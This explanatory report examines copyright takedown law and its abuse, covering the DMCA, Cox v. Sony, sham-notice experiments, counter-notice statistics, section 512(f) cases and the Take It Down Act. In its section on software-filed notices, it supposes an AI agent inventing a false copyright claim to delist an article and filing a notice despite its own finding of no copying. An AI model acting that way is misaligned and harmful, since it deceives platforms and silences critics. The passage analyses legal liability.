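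A host could check whether a post is lawful before removing it, since it would owe no damages for leaving a lawful post up. But checking takes staff time, and hard cases require expensive staff. GitHub has lawyers and engineers review complaints that a project helps people bypass copy protection. It received 645 of these complaints in 2025, and TorrentFreak reports that GitHub leaves the code up when it can't tell whether a complaint is valid. GitHub's business depends on developers trusting it with their work, while a host that sells cheap web space has less reason to review complaints this carefully.

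Congress designed the system to favour removal because, if hosts waited for proof, a novelist who found a pirated copy of a new book might have to sue before anyone took it down. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images, also favours removal, since it penalises platforms that ignore valid requests and protects those that remove too much in good faith. Few people would want a platform to wait for a court ruling before removing such an image.

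### Cox v. Sony

In March 2026 the US Supreme Court made it less risky for some companies to ignore notices, in a case against Cox Communications, an internet provider. Cox received more than 163,000 notices that subscribers were infringing copyright but cut off only a handful of subscribers, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026). It had no reasonable policy for repeat infringers, so it couldn't use the safe harbour. Sony and other music companies had sued, and a jury had awarded them $1 billion.

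The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that verdict. It held that a company is liable for contributing to someone else's infringement only if it induced the infringement or provided a service tailored to it. Knowing that some customers will infringe isn't enough. Justice Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had gone too far. She warned that access providers now have little reason to comply with the DMCA because they face no realistic risk of this kind of liability.

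Access providers don't store their customers' posts, though, so the notices they get mainly concern whose connection to cut off. Critics have more to fear from hosts and search engines, and the ruling's effect on them is less clear. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, think hosts may now argue they lacked the necessary intent even after receiving a notice about a specific item. They also suggest a search engine may be in nearly the same position as an access provider, since linking to a page doesn't show an intent to promote infringement. If they are right, Google could have refused to delist Press Gazette's articles at little legal risk, even without the safe harbour.

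Lower courts have started to disagree about when hosts are directly liable for copyright infringement. Six days after the Supreme Court's Cox decision limited liability for other people's infringement, a federal judge in California let a photographer's company proceed with claims against Twitter. The company says it sent takedown requests covering 111 works and that Twitter did nothing. The judge reasoned that a platform that ignores such requests may be infringing directly, in which case the Cox limits wouldn't protect it. *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, criticises this reasoning and notes that another California court rejected a similar argument against YouTube in June.

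GitHub and the record companies each read the Cox ruling in ways that suit them. GitHub's *Developer policy update* (2026) welcomes it as legal certainty for services that host user uploads, and GitHub has elsewhere called it a "landmark victory". The RIAA (2026), which represents US record companies, calls the decision "narrow" and says it covers only companies that "do not themselves copy, host, distribute, or publish infringing material". On that reading, the decision doesn't cover GitHub, which is a host. The Court's test is worded more broadly than the RIAA suggests, but the case was about an internet access provider, so a host that relied on the ruling would be taking a risk.

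Most hosts will probably keep following the DMCA's takedown rules, even though the Supreme Court has narrowed their liability for users' copyright infringement. If they stopped, they would lose a safe harbour they already know how to use and have to rely on a defence that courts have barely tested. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, expects most providers to keep following the DMCA for the extra protection. A host with European users can also lose its protection under EU law if it knows about illegal material and leaves it up. The ruling may matter more in doubtful cases, where a host that wants to side with its user now has a better argument for doing so.

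Platforms show little sign yet of resisting notices. Van der Sar reports in *Reddit's Copyright Removals Rise as Repeat Infringer Bans Drop* that Reddit removed almost 259,000 items over copyright in the first half of 2026, 19% more than in the previous six months. The number of communities it banned for repeat infringement fell by 79%, to 118. The drop in bans may mean that Reddit has become less worried about repeat infringers, but the company gives no explanation, and nearly half of the period came before the ruling.

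### Researchers who sent sham notices

In the 2000s and early 2010s, researchers sent web hosts false complaints to test how carefully the hosts checked them. In 2003 an Oxford team put part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* on two websites, one British and one American, with a clear statement that the text was in the public domain. They then complained to both hosts from a free Hotmail address on behalf of a nonexistent "John Stuart Mill Heritage Foundation". The British host removed the page within 24 hours. The American host asked for a statement of good faith, and the researchers stopped because making one would have been fraudulent. They suspected that the American host would also have removed the page if they had continued, since nobody there seemed to have looked at the page.

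*The Multatuli Project* (Nas, 2004) describes a larger test by the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom. The group uploaded an 1871 text by the Dutch writer Multatuli to ten internet providers. The first line gave the date, and the last said that the work was in the public domain. Posing as the legal adviser to a fictional "E.D. Dekkers society", the group then claimed the copyright from a Hotmail address. The group's fictional customer never replied to any provider, so each had to decide for itself.

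Seven of the ten providers removed the text. The fastest took three hours and told the complainant that it normally required written proof but had made an exception. Two others sent the complainant a questionnaire asking for identification and evidence. The group gave a made-up address and the telephone number of Rotterdam City Hall and offered no evidence, but both providers told their customer to take the page down. One host, without being asked, sent the complainant its customer's address, telephone number, private email address and year of birth.

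Only two of the ten providers used any judgement, and both left the text up. XS4ALL had read the page and pointed out that the author was long dead, while UPC didn't trust a complaint from an anonymous Hotmail account. The third provider that left the text up, Freeler, sent only automatic replies, so an honest complaint would have had no effect either.

Rishabh Dara ran a similar test in India in 2011, described in *Intermediary Liability in India*. New rules there required online services to act within 36 hours on complaints about many kinds of content, including material considered "disparaging" or harmful to minors. Dara sent deliberately flawed notices to seven companies, and six removed more than they had to. India's Supreme Court narrowed the rules in 2015, so that services had to act only on a court order or a government notification.

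These were small tests of how some companies behaved under laws that have since changed. Some hosts, such as WordPress.com, are much more careful now. But Google's removal of the Press Gazette stories in 2026 suggests that the problem persists. The Dutch test is also more realistic than it looks, because its customer never replied and most real customers don't either.

### How often do people contest a removal?

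YouTube publishes the best figures, which show that people contest removals through its public form more often than removals through its restricted tools. The 2021 figures come from Plagiarism Today's *7 Takeaways from YouTube’s Copyright Transparency Report*, and the later ones come from YouTube.

| Tool used for the removal | Contested, January to June 2021 | Contested, July to December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
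| Public form | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Copyright Match Tool | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Enterprise form | 1.9% | 1.5% |

By 2025 the counter-notice rate for the public form had reached 9.9%, or about 267,000 counter-notices, according to TorrentFreak. More false complaints may be getting past the reviewers, or more users may have learned how to reply.

YouTube sent complainants only 21.4% of the counter-notices it received about removals in the second half of 2023. It rejected 75.8% because they lacked something the law requires or didn't explain why the user had a right to the material. One common inadequate explanation is "I gave credit to the copyright owner", which isn't the same as having permission. Some of the rejected users presumably had a good case and explained it badly. If YouTube forwarded the same 21.4% of counter-notices about removals requested through the public form, complainants saw a counter-notice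 for only about 1.6% of those removals.

YouTube also has a separate system, Content ID, which automatically compares videos with files supplied by a few thousand approved copyright owners. An owner whose file matches can block the video, but usually takes its advertising income instead. In 2025 Content ID produced 2.5 billion claims. Users disputed 0.51% of them and won 67% of those disputes, or about 8.7 million claims.

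The two thirds of disputes that users win are not a reliable guide to how many Content ID claims are wrong overall, because people with a strong case are more likely to dispute a claim, and a user also wins if the owner doesn't answer within 30 days. The 99.49% of claims that nobody disputed may also include errors, since someone whose holiday video earns nothing has little reason to argue about who gets the advertising money.

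In the second half of 2023, copyright owners rejected about 1.4 million disputes, and 94% of the users who had filed them gave up. Appeals, including some from users who had skipped the initial dispute, succeeded 54% of the time. When an appeal fails, the owner has to file a formal removal request to maintain the claim, and can give the user seven days to back down before the removal counts against their account. Of nearly 82,000 failed appeals, 84% ended with the user cancelling the appeal or deleting the video, and only 2,996 led to a counter-notice.

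Most of these users gave up when the next step put their account at risk. They had already argued their case at least once, which suggests that they cared about the video and believed they had a right to it, though many of those who gave up were probably wrong about that.

### Why targets give up

Some targets never find out that there is anything to contest. Google may not tell a publisher that it has delisted a page, and a notice sent by email can end up in a spam folder.

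Those who do find out have to identify themselves to contest the takedown. YouTube's *Submit a copyright counter notification* tells users to give their full legal name, not a company or channel name. The complainant then receives that name and the user's address. This is reasonable when a film studio complains about a fan's upload, since the studio can't sue someone it can't find. But the complainant may have used a false name and a disposable email address, in which case they learn the target's identity without revealing their own.

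Disputing a false copyright complaint is especially dangerous for journalists in exile. Suppose an Uzbek reporter runs a channel under a pseudonym from an apartment in Europe, and someone working for the government she left fills in a form to file a false complaint against one of her videos. The video stays down unless she replies, but if she does, the government may get her name, address and telephone number. It can also use her name to find her relatives at home. The complaint doesn't need to be convincing for this to work, because the government would still have her details if she won the dispute.

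Techdirt reported in 2014 that Islamic extremists had used YouTube's copyright dispute process to get the personal details of critics. YouTube's *Respond to a counter notification* says that an authorised representative can file for the user, so a lawyer or press-freedom group could handle the paperwork. But the DMCA requires the *subscriber's* name, address and telephone number, so it isn't clear that a representative could keep those details private.

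Targets also worry about being taken to court. YouTube says fewer than 1% of counter-notices lead to a lawsuit, but people who expect to be sued are less likely to file a counter-notice in the first place. Users also face the same damages that frighten hosts. A 1% chance of a $30,000 award is an expected cost of $300 before legal fees, which is more than many videos will ever earn. The prospect of an Arizona court case stopped the Mexican reporter Daniel Sánchez from restoring his article.

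Losing an account often hurts a critic more than losing any one post. A copyright removal on YouTube normally brings a "strike", and YouTube can close a channel that collects three within 90 days. A successful counter-notice clears the strike, so a critic with two strikes has good reason to file one. The risk of another strike also gives her good reason to delete anything else that might attract a complaint, including lawful videos about the same powerful person.

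Restoring the material also takes about two weeks, even when the target does everything right. That delay hardly matters for a guitar lesson that people will watch for years, but a report about a candidate that comes down ten days before an election will come back after the vote, so the complainant can get what they wanted even if they lose the dispute.

### Complaining in public

Going to the press can work better than the official procedure. Samantha Shokin, the musician whose counter-notices failed, got her recording back after a reporter from 404 Media emailed Media Nov, the company that had claimed it. Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) reports that the company withdrew its claim within minutes. The company explained that the video "has not generated revenue or received views", although it had 125,000 views.

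Many YouTube creators complain publicly about copyright enforcement, so counter-notice rates understate how many people object. *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (2024) analyses 135 videos of such complaints, often about claims that the creators considered false or that ignored fair use. But a public complaint works best for someone with an audience or a sympathetic reporter, and it's a poor option for anyone trying to avoid attention.

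### A survey and a laboratory experiment

Notices may also discourage people from posting things that nobody has complained about. For *Privacy and Legal Automation* (2019), the legal scholar Jon Penney surveyed American internet users about how they would react to a DMCA notice. Many said they would share less afterwards, and many said they wouldn't challenge a notice even if they thought it was wrong. Their answers are only a rough guide to what they would actually do. The law intends some of this caution when the person has been posting pirated films, but a journalist who reacts the same way could drop a subject altogether.

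Outside a laboratory, it is hard to tell whether a user who doesn't contest a removal was wronged or knows it was justified. In *Using Experimental Evidence to Improve Delegated Enforcement* (2022), Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec had participants play hosts and creators in a game where the researchers knew which material was lawful. Under rules modelled on notice and takedown, hosts removed too much and creators complained too little. Participants faced no death threats, foreign courts or lost accounts, so the basic incentives are enough to produce both problems.

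Fiala and Husovec then let creators take their complaints to an independent body, with the host paying the fee if it had been wrong. Hosts made better decisions because a wrongful removal now cost them money, and creators contested more of the bad decisions because those with a good case could expect to get the fee back. Real disputes are harder to settle, since an outside body would have to work out for itself whether a video was lawful. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users a similar option, and a platform that loses generally pays the fees but doesn't have to follow the decision.

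## What does the law do to people who file false complaints?

In the United States, someone whose content is removed because of a false copyright notice can sue the sender under section 512(f) of the DMCA. They have to prove that the sender "knowingly" misrepresented that the content infringed copyright, and most cases are decided on that "knowingly" requirement. The misrepresentation must also be material, meaning it affected what the service did, so a trivial slip in the notice wouldn't count.

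The service can sue too. So can a copyright owner, because the section also covers lies in counter-notices. *A 512(f) Case Survived a Motion to Dismiss. Guess What Happened Next*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes an October 2025 ruling against a man who sold pirated copies of a survival handbook. He had sworn in a counter-notice that his listing wasn't infringing, after checking only with his suppliers. The court called that wilful blindness and ruled for the copyright owner.

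The winner can recover damages, costs and legal fees, but only for harm that resulted from an actual removal, so the sender of a false notice owes the target nothing if the service rejects it. A critic whose blog earns no money may have little to claim even when the notice succeeds. Courts disagree on whether the section lets them order a sender to stop. A Texas court held in September 2026 that it provides only for money, while others have granted such orders.

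Targets of false DMCA notices often can't sue under other laws. In another September 2026 ruling, an Oregon court let an artist pursue a section 512(f) claim over notices that got artwork removed from Etsy, but it dismissed a state-law claim for interfering with the artist's business because the federal section displaced it. Section 512(f) doesn't cover complaints made outside the DMCA, so someone who loses an account to false platform reports, or a domain to a false phishing complaint, has to rely on general law such as defamation.

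### From Diebold to the dancing baby

The best-known win for critics came in 2004, against the voting machine maker Diebold. Plagiarism Today's *What Happens When AI Files Bad DMCA Takedowns* calls it perhaps "the poster child of these cases". Students had published leaked emails about problems with Diebold's machines, and the company sent copyright notices to the students' internet providers. A federal court in California found that no reasonable copyright holder could have thought that copyright protected the emails about those problems, and Diebold paid $125,000.

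The Diebold court had asked what the company should have known. Within months a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, was more lenient toward senders in *Rossi*. The film studios' trade association had complained about a website that advertised downloadable films but had none, and the association had not tried to download one. The court held that an honest belief in infringement was enough, even if a reasonable person would have checked.

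The same appeals court ruled in *Lenz v. Universal* in 2015 that a copyright owner must consider fair use before sending a notice. But it kept the subjective test, so an owner who considers fair use and honestly reaches the wrong answer isn't liable. The case concerned a 29-second video that Stephanie Lenz posted in 2007 of her toddler dancing to a Prince song. Universal had it removed, and the parties settled in 2018, eleven years after the removal.

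Goldman, a law professor who follows these cases, predicted after *Lenz* that a sender could defeat most claims by testifying that they had considered fair use and decided it probably didn't apply. Targets have rarely won since. A company called Alper Automotive won at trial and on appeal, but several others won only because the sender never appeared in court. One of those cases involved a critic, the student journalist Oliver Hotham, who had published an interview with a group called Straight Pride UK. The group then used a copyright notice to remove it from WordPress.com. Hotham and Automattic, which runs WordPress.com, won about $25,000, nearly all of it legal fees, from a defendant in Britain who ignored the case. Targets who sue can also end up owing money. Goldman's blog records a plaintiff under section 512(f) who had to pay the defence $91,000.

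### Channel 781

The 2026 ruling against Channel 781 shows how little the sender of a takedown notice needs to do to avoid liability. The channel's volunteer journalists post short clips of government meetings in Waltham, Massachusetts, taken from recordings by Waltham Community Access Corporation (WCAC), which runs the city's public access station. In September 2023, WCAC sent YouTube three notices about fifteen clips. YouTube removed them and disabled the whole channel days before a local election. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which represents Channel 781, YouTube took two months to restore the videos, and only after EFF had intervened at length.

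WCAC's review consisted mainly of one employee, Chris Wangler, reading an email about fair use and watching a short YouTube video on it. He decided that some of Channel 781's clips might be fair use. WCAC then targeted only clips that reproduced its recordings with nothing added except a title.

On 18 August 2026 the court held that no reasonable jury could find that WCAC lacked an honest belief in infringement. It accepted that Wangler's analysis "may have been deficient", and EFF reports that the judge "would have reached the opposite conclusion" on fair use. Wangler had overlooked that the clips were short and the recordings factual, and had given little or no weight to whether the clips harmed any market for the recordings. Under the subjective test, these errors did not matter because he had considered fair use.

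WCAC also had other reasons to want the clips gone. It objected to people using its footage to criticise local officials, and it sent its notices shortly after Channel 781 posted a campaign statement by the mayor that WCAC had put online by mistake. The court said that a motive to censor would be irrelevant if WCAC had properly considered fair use. EFF replies that the motive is evidence about whether the belief was genuine. This seems right, but Wangler's decision to leave some clips alone is evidence that it was, since someone using copyright purely as a pretext might have reported everything.

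EFF wants courts to require a belief that is both honest and reasonable, and plans to appeal to the First Circuit. The court's reading fits the word "knowingly" better. It also protects a photographer who sends a notice in good faith and later loses an argument about fair use, which even judges find difficult. But a sender who understands fair use well now runs a greater risk of liability than one who has watched a short video about it. A reasonableness test would remove the advantage of knowing less without punishing every mistake, though some small copyright owners would probably send fewer valid notices for fear of being sued.

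The appeal won't make much difference to people who forge evidence, because someone who backdates a copy of an article knows the claim is false under either test. The target's problem is finding out who did it. The DMCA lets a complainant get a subpoena from a court clerk to identify an anonymous poster, but it gives the target no similar way to identify an anonymous complainant. The target has to sue an unknown person first and then persuade a judge to order the service to hand over its records.

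### Google sues two men who never appear

In November 2023, Google used its own records to sue Nguyen Van Duc and Pham Van Thien, two men believed to live in Vietnam. Google accused them of using at least 65 accounts to send false notices about more than 117,000 web addresses. Many of the addresses belonged to T-shirt shops that competed with websites connected to the two men. TorrentFreak's *Google Wins Lawsuit Against Scammers Who ‘Weaponized’ DMCA Takedowns* reports that the notices used invented names and impersonated celebrities, including Elon Musk. The men allegedly advertised the method in a YouTube video that promised to show viewers how to reach the top of Google in three minutes with "Fake DMCA complaints".

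Google notified the defendants of the case through their Gmail accounts and by text message, but they never responded. The court rejected Google's first request for a default judgment (a win without a trial when the other side doesn't defend the case) but granted the second on 27 September 2024. Google had not asked for money.

In *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al*, Davila (2024) permanently bans the defendants from sending Google notices based on false claims of ownership and from creating Google accounts. They also may not use Google's products to promote their websites or harm anyone else, or help others do any of these things.

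Google could have closed the accounts and ignored the notices without going to court. The order adds the threat of punishment for contempt, which means little to someone in Vietnam unless they travel to the United States or keep money there. The order also doesn't stop them from opening an account under another name, although Google could go back to the same court if it caught them. TorrentFreak thought the order was unlikely to have much effect on other scammers. The T-shirt shops got no compensation from it.

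The case is more useful as a model. Each shop probably saw only a few notices from names it didn't recognise, whereas Google could connect 65 accounts to two people. Google also sued for breach of contract, because the men had broken the terms they accepted when they opened the accounts. A platform could bring a contract claim against people who file false reports under its own rules, which section 512(f) doesn't cover. Neither claim is limited to disputes between businesses, so Google could also sue someone who gets news articles delisted in the same way.

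### A cheaper court

A federal lawsuit makes little sense for a target with a few thousand dollars at stake, because it would cost far more than that. In 2020 Congress created the Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal within the Copyright Office that can award up to $30,000 and hears section 512(f) claims as well as ordinary infringement claims. The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) reported in February that people had filed more than 1,700 claims since the Board opened in June 2022, and judged the Board a considerable success.

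The Copyright Claims Board does little to deter people who send dishonest takedown notices, because anyone accused there can opt out, and the target then has to go to federal court or give up. An anonymous sender doesn't need to opt out if nobody can find them.

The Board can also be used to pressure critics. Writing for EFF on 1 December 2026, Trendacosta (2026) warned in *A New Tactic for Copyright Trolls Emerges* that copyright trolls, who make a business of extracting money through copyright claims, were using a new tactic that threatens free expression. Trendacosta calls the Board a "pseudo-court" and points out that people can opt out only "in theory", because they have to receive the instructions and act on them in time. Someone who mistakes the papers for spam could end up owing money without having argued their case. In early 2024, *A Copyright Small Claims Update* (Authors Alliance,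 2024) found that about half of the Board's first 18 final determinations were defaults. The sample is small and old, and a default doesn't mean that the claim was false.

Supporters of the Copyright Claims Board think its rules keep trolls away. The Illusion of More's *Where Are All the Trolls at the CCB?* points to a cap on the number of claims a person can file each year, financial penalties for deliberate abuse and the Board's power to ban a claimant for a year. The Board used that last power in December 2024, when it dismissed all of one man's claims, which contained various misstatements, and barred him from filing for a year. According to Plagiarism Today's *3 Updates from the Copyright Claims Board* (2025), he filed again with someone else as the claimant. The Board recognised his name on the copyright registrations and extended the ban to February 2026.

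It caught him because claimants have to supply documents. Senders of takedown notices don't need a registration, so they could get around a ban on one name much more easily.

### Who holds the belief when software files?

A DMCA notice states a good-faith belief that the material infringes. If software finds the page, writes the notice and submits it, a person may never have thought about that page. Media Nov Records' claim against the musician Samantha Shokin could be an example. Gault reports that the company was one year old and the recording was five years old. Anyone who compared those dates would have had a reason to check the claim again, but perhaps nobody compared them.

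Plagiarism Today argues that the person whose name is on the notice is responsible, however much of the work a machine did. The statute supports this, since it requires the signature of a person authorised to act for the owner. An AI agent can't owe damages, so a court would have to look for a person or company behind it. Under section 512(f), the target must also show that the responsible person knew the claim was false, which is harder to show the less that person checked. For this reason, Plagiarism Today expects AI to give senders "a level of plausible deniability".

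Courts have come close to deciding whether a human must review takedown notices, but they haven't settled it. In *Disney v. Hotfile*, Warner Bros. had used software to remove files from Hotfile, a storage site, including some it didn't own. The software searched for words in file names, so a search for the film *The Box* also caught unrelated files with "the box" in their titles. Warner argued that these were honest errors. In 2013 a federal judge in Florida let Hotfile's claim go towards trial because there was evidence that Warner had deliberately targeted some files it knew it had no right to remove. The judge noted that no earlier decision had dealt with human review. The companies settled before a jury could hear the claim.

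*Lenz* similarly leaves open whether senders can rely on software to consider fair use. The Ninth Circuit's 2015 opinion suggested that algorithms might be acceptable, but the judges deleted that passage when they amended the opinion in 2016. Plagiarism Today reads *Lenz* less cautiously, as permitting automated notices if the software takes some account of fair use. Another court has since let a claim against a sender of automated notices proceed, in *Enttech v. Okularity*, so automation alone is not a complete defence.

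Suppose a casino owner tells an AI agent to copy a critical article onto a new site, backdate the copy and report the original. The owner knows the complaint is false, and using software to write it doesn't change that. The outcome is less clear if the owner asks the agent only to "get this article off Google" and the agent comes up with the copyright claim itself, because the owner might never have read the notice. A court could still find wilful blindness if the owner suspected the claim was false and avoided finding out. The courts in *Lenz* and the survival-book case both accepted that wilful blindness can amount to knowledge.

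An agent might also record that it compared two articles and found no copying, then file the notice anyway. That record would be excellent evidence that the notice was wrong, but it's unsettled whether it would prove that the *user* knew, particularly if the user never opened the file. In the Channel 781 case, the court relied on what a human employee had read and decided. If an agent adds a paragraph on fair use to every notice and nobody reads it, it's hard to say whether a court would accept that in place of an employee's review.

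Knowledge should be easier to prove after someone has told the sender about the errors. Enforcity, for example, kept sending unusable notices for months after Automattic first contacted it. A firm in that position can hardly claim not to have known that its software made mistakes, though it could still claim not to have known about the mistake in a particular notice.

Requiring human approval would help only if the person checks the notices. Tracer, a brand-protection firm that has filed notices for Nintendo over AI-generated pictures of Mario, says that everything its AI assistant proposes goes to a person for approval. A court could question that person, but the approval step may not help the target much if the person approves hundreds of notices an hour and sincerely believes that the software is reliable.

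### Suspending the filer

Under Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform must warn people who "frequently" send "manifestly unfounded" notices and then stop processing their notices for a reasonable time. This penalty doesn't require proof that the sender lied. US law has no equivalent rule for takedown notices, and the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images, has no penalty for false requests.

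| | Section 512(f) | Article 23 | Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts against the filer | A court, if someone sues | The platform | Nobody, under the Act itself |
| What the filer must have done | Knowingly made a false claim that led to a removal or restoration | Frequently sent plainly unfounded notices | Not applicable |
| What happens to the filer | Pays damages and legal fees | Loses the use of the notice system for a time | Nothing |
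| What the target gets | Money, if the filer can be found and can pay | No money | No counter-notice or compensation |

Article 23 works well against careless bulk senders. A platform has to consider how many bad notices someone sent, what share of their total these made up and how serious the consequences were. It should also consider the sender's intent where it can, but doesn't have to prove it. So a firm that kept sending notices about pages that don't exist could lose access even if all its staff were honest.

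The threshold protects people with weak but sincere complaints. Under the Act's recitals, which explain how to read it, a notice is manifestly unfounded only if this is "evident to a layperson, without any substantive analysis". A dispute over fair quotation would rarely meet that test, and a convincing forgery might not either. Someone who uses a new email address each time can also easily escape the suspension.

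The article also applies only to online platforms, excluding small ones, so it doesn't cover ordinary web hosts or Google's search engine. As worded, it covers legal notices and complaints about platforms' decisions, but not reports that a post breaks the platform's own rules, so it wouldn't cover most of the mass reporting in Vietnam. Even where the article applies, it doesn't restore a journalist's video. She would have to use the platform's appeal process.

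### Forty-eight hours

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images without consent, but the penalties for breaking its removal rules apply only to platforms. A service that misses the 48-hour deadline for removing an image, or any identical copies it knows about, faces a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). A service that removes a lawful picture in good faith faces no penalty, so platforms have an even stronger reason than under the DMCA to remove images before checking the request. Because the rule also covers copies, a single false request could take down several lawful posts.

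This has limited use for silencing critics. The request has to identify an intimate image, and anyone who opens the page can see that an article about a casino company doesn't qualify. Lawful pictures that contain nudity, such as news photographs of a protest or of abused prisoners, are easier to get removed. A platform can't tell from the picture whether the person in it agreed to its publication, and it has two days to decide.

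When the FTC began enforcing these duties in May 2026, its first public steps concerned services that neglect victims. It opened a website, TakeItDown.ftc.gov, where people can report platforms that leave images up or offer no way to request removal. It also wrote to 12 "nudify" sites, which use AI to make fake nude pictures of real people. According to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026), the FTC told the companies to comply immediately or face legal action. It added that it had not formally found any violation. NCOSE, a campaign group that backed the Act, reports the first domain name seizures under the Act in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*.

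All of that is about platforms that remove too little. The FTC's (2026) guidance recommends giving each request a tracking number and telling victims what is happening. Platforms that follow this advice will have records that someone could use to count false requests, but the early reports on enforcement contain no such count. So it isn't yet known whether people are abusing the Act, and the lack of reported cases after a few months is only weak evidence that they aren't.

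There is a very strong case for removing intimate images quickly. Other people can save and repost an image within minutes, and each copy gives the victim another page to find and report. A blackmailer also has more power over the victim while the image stays up. NCOSE brought a coordinator of its survivor services when it briefed the FTC on why enforcement mattered. Removing an image after two weeks can't undo the harm of strangers having seen it, whereas a journalist whose article is down for two weeks loses readers but gets the article back.

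Copying the DMCA's counter-notice into the Act would be a mistake, because an abusive former partner could swear that the picture was lawful, and the platform would have to put it back unless the victim went to court within about two weeks. A better safeguard would keep the image down while a person at the platform reviewed the poster's objection, and wouldn't give either side the other's address. Congress could also penalize people who knowingly lie in a takedown request. An FTC fine would be safer than letting the poster sue, because some victims might worry that an abuser would sue them over an honest request.

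The NO FAKES bill, a proposed US law on AI imitations of people's voices and appearance, would give targets of false complaints less protection than the DMCA does. A platform could owe $5,000 for each copy it left up after a complaint. EFF objects that a speaker who wanted the material restored would have to go to court within 14 days, whereas under the DMCA the complainant must sue to keep it down. The bill would penalize senders of false notices, but again only those who know they are lying.

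## How do platforms defend themselves, and what does that cost honest complainants?

Courts rarely punish false complaints, so critics depend mostly on checks by the companies that receive them. Those checks also stop some honest complaints, usually from first-time filers, who make more mistakes on the form and have no record with the company.

### Reading every notice

Automattic's staff read each copyright notice they receive to check whether it is complete and whether the material might be fair use. In the second half of 2024, the company received 2,016 notices about WordPress.com. It removed something in response to 16% of them and rejected 75% as incomplete and 8% as abusive. Users sent only six counter-notices in those six months, about one for every 50 notices that led to a removal. The rate of counter-notices was several times higher on YouTube's public form. The two companies count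 differently, and some of the blogs may have been abandoned, but this is decent evidence that careful reading results in few wrongful removals.

The 75% includes honest complainants, but Automattic doesn't say how many incomplete notices came from people whose work had been copied. If a novelist finds her book on a blog and leaves the statement of good faith out of her notice, Automattic rejects it, even though she is right about the piracy. She can correct the notice and send it again if she understands what was wrong.

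Careful review at one company can also send complainants to another. An older TorrentFreak article reported that copyright owners had asked Google to delist over 13,100 WordPress.com addresses in a year when Automattic, which runs WordPress.com, received fewer than 10,000 notices. Automattic attributed this to complainants looking for "the path of least resistance".

Google refuses some complaints against critics. *Beyond the DMCA* (Donaldson, 2017), an account from inside the company, mentions a doctor who tried to have a document about the suspension of his medical licence removed by claiming copyright in his signature. A reviewer can reject that claim from the complaint form alone, which wasn't possible with the notices against Press Gazette.

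Reading every request would take a large staff, even at the largest companies. Microsoft received 5.9 million copyright requests for Bing in the first half of 2026. Reviewing them at five minutes each would keep more than 500 people busy full time, and many requests list dozens of web addresses.

But the companies don't need to read everything with the same care. In the data that Ibosiola and colleagues studied, the smallest 90% of senders reported only 550,000 addresses in all of 2017. At five minutes per address, about 25 people could have checked them all. Even if the volume has grown fivefold, 125 reviewers is not many for Google. These checks would still miss senders like DRF Corporation, whose 10,000 requests would put it well outside that group.

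### Faster tools for known senders

Google and YouTube both give better tools to bulk senders who have shown that they need them and can use them properly. Donaldson says Google set up its Trusted Copyright Removal Program partly because small senders made proportionately more errors, while large senders needed to submit many web addresses and required different oversight. Most of the volume already came from a small group of trusted partners.

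Google still relied on this argument when it told Press Gazette that most removals come from senders with "a proven track record", Waugh reports. That is very plausible, given how many notices Link-Busters sends, but it doesn't explain why Google accepted the notices against Press Gazette or how it treats first-time senders.

YouTube has several levels of access to its copyright tools. Anyone can use the public form. Someone who has made one valid removal request can use the Copyright Match Tool, which looks for further copies of the removed video. Content ID is open to about 7,700 partners who have shown that they need it, understand copyright and have the staff to run it.

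YouTube restricts access to Content ID because a single mistake in it can affect many videos. A news channel once uploaded NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover as a reference file, and this led to claims against everyone else who had used the footage, including NASA. Attempted abuse is far rarer in the restricted tools than on the public form. Some of that difference must come from whom YouTube lets in, rather than how it supervises them afterwards.

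A sender's good record is also weak evidence about unusual cases. A firm that has correctly reported a million pirated films can still wrongly report a film review, so it would make sense for platforms to check a trusted sender's notice when it targets a kind of page the sender doesn't normally report.

This arrangement takes up small copyright owners' time. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* notes that many more of them would like access to Content ID. An independent film-maker can use it through a service provider, or search for copies and report them herself.

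### Proof of identity and ownership

Pedro Dias, who worked on search quality at Google for six years, told Waugh that it was "bonkers" not to check a sender's ID or whether the claim was legitimate. In July 2026, the trade site Search Engine Roundtable reported on a notice from someone who apparently lived on an uninhabited island near Antarctica.

Google's *Misuse Policy* requires people who file on someone else's behalf to provide proof of authorisation. But the form apparently requires this proof only from senders who say they are representatives, so a dishonest sender can avoid it by claiming to be the owner.

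An identity check would make it harder to pose as Investigate Europe or L'Oréal, but it wouldn't stop real owners from misusing their own copyright. A backdated copy could also pass a quick ownership check.

YouTube has a less burdensome check for cases of possible fair use. It sometimes asks complainants to confirm that they have considered fair use, and leaves the video up if they don't answer adequately. Answering takes an honest owner a few minutes. The question probably stops some careless scripts, but an AI agent could easily answer it.

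Demands for proof are hardest on people who have good reasons not to identify themselves. A woman who sells videos under a stage name may want pirated copies removed without sending anyone her passport. A photographer will usually have the original file, but someone whose only copy was on a lost phone may have no proof. YouTube's "invalid" category includes people who didn't supply necessary information when asked, and some of them presumably owned the work.

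### Suspensions and limits on volume

Under its Misuse Policy, Google typically warns people who repeatedly file "manifestly unfounded" notices. If they continue, it closes their requests unread for six months. For fraud, it can suspend someone indefinitely without warning. Senders who use automated tools are responsible for checking every notice, and those who file large numbers of bad notices can be penalized even if some of their requests are valid.

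A rule that revokes a removal firm's access when its software invents addresses can hurt honest clients, because the creators who hired the firm lose its valid notices too.

The policy sensibly makes an exception for copyright owners, who can still send requests by post while suspended. Someone with one real complaint can afford to mail a letter, but printing and posting 10,000 false notices would be expensive.

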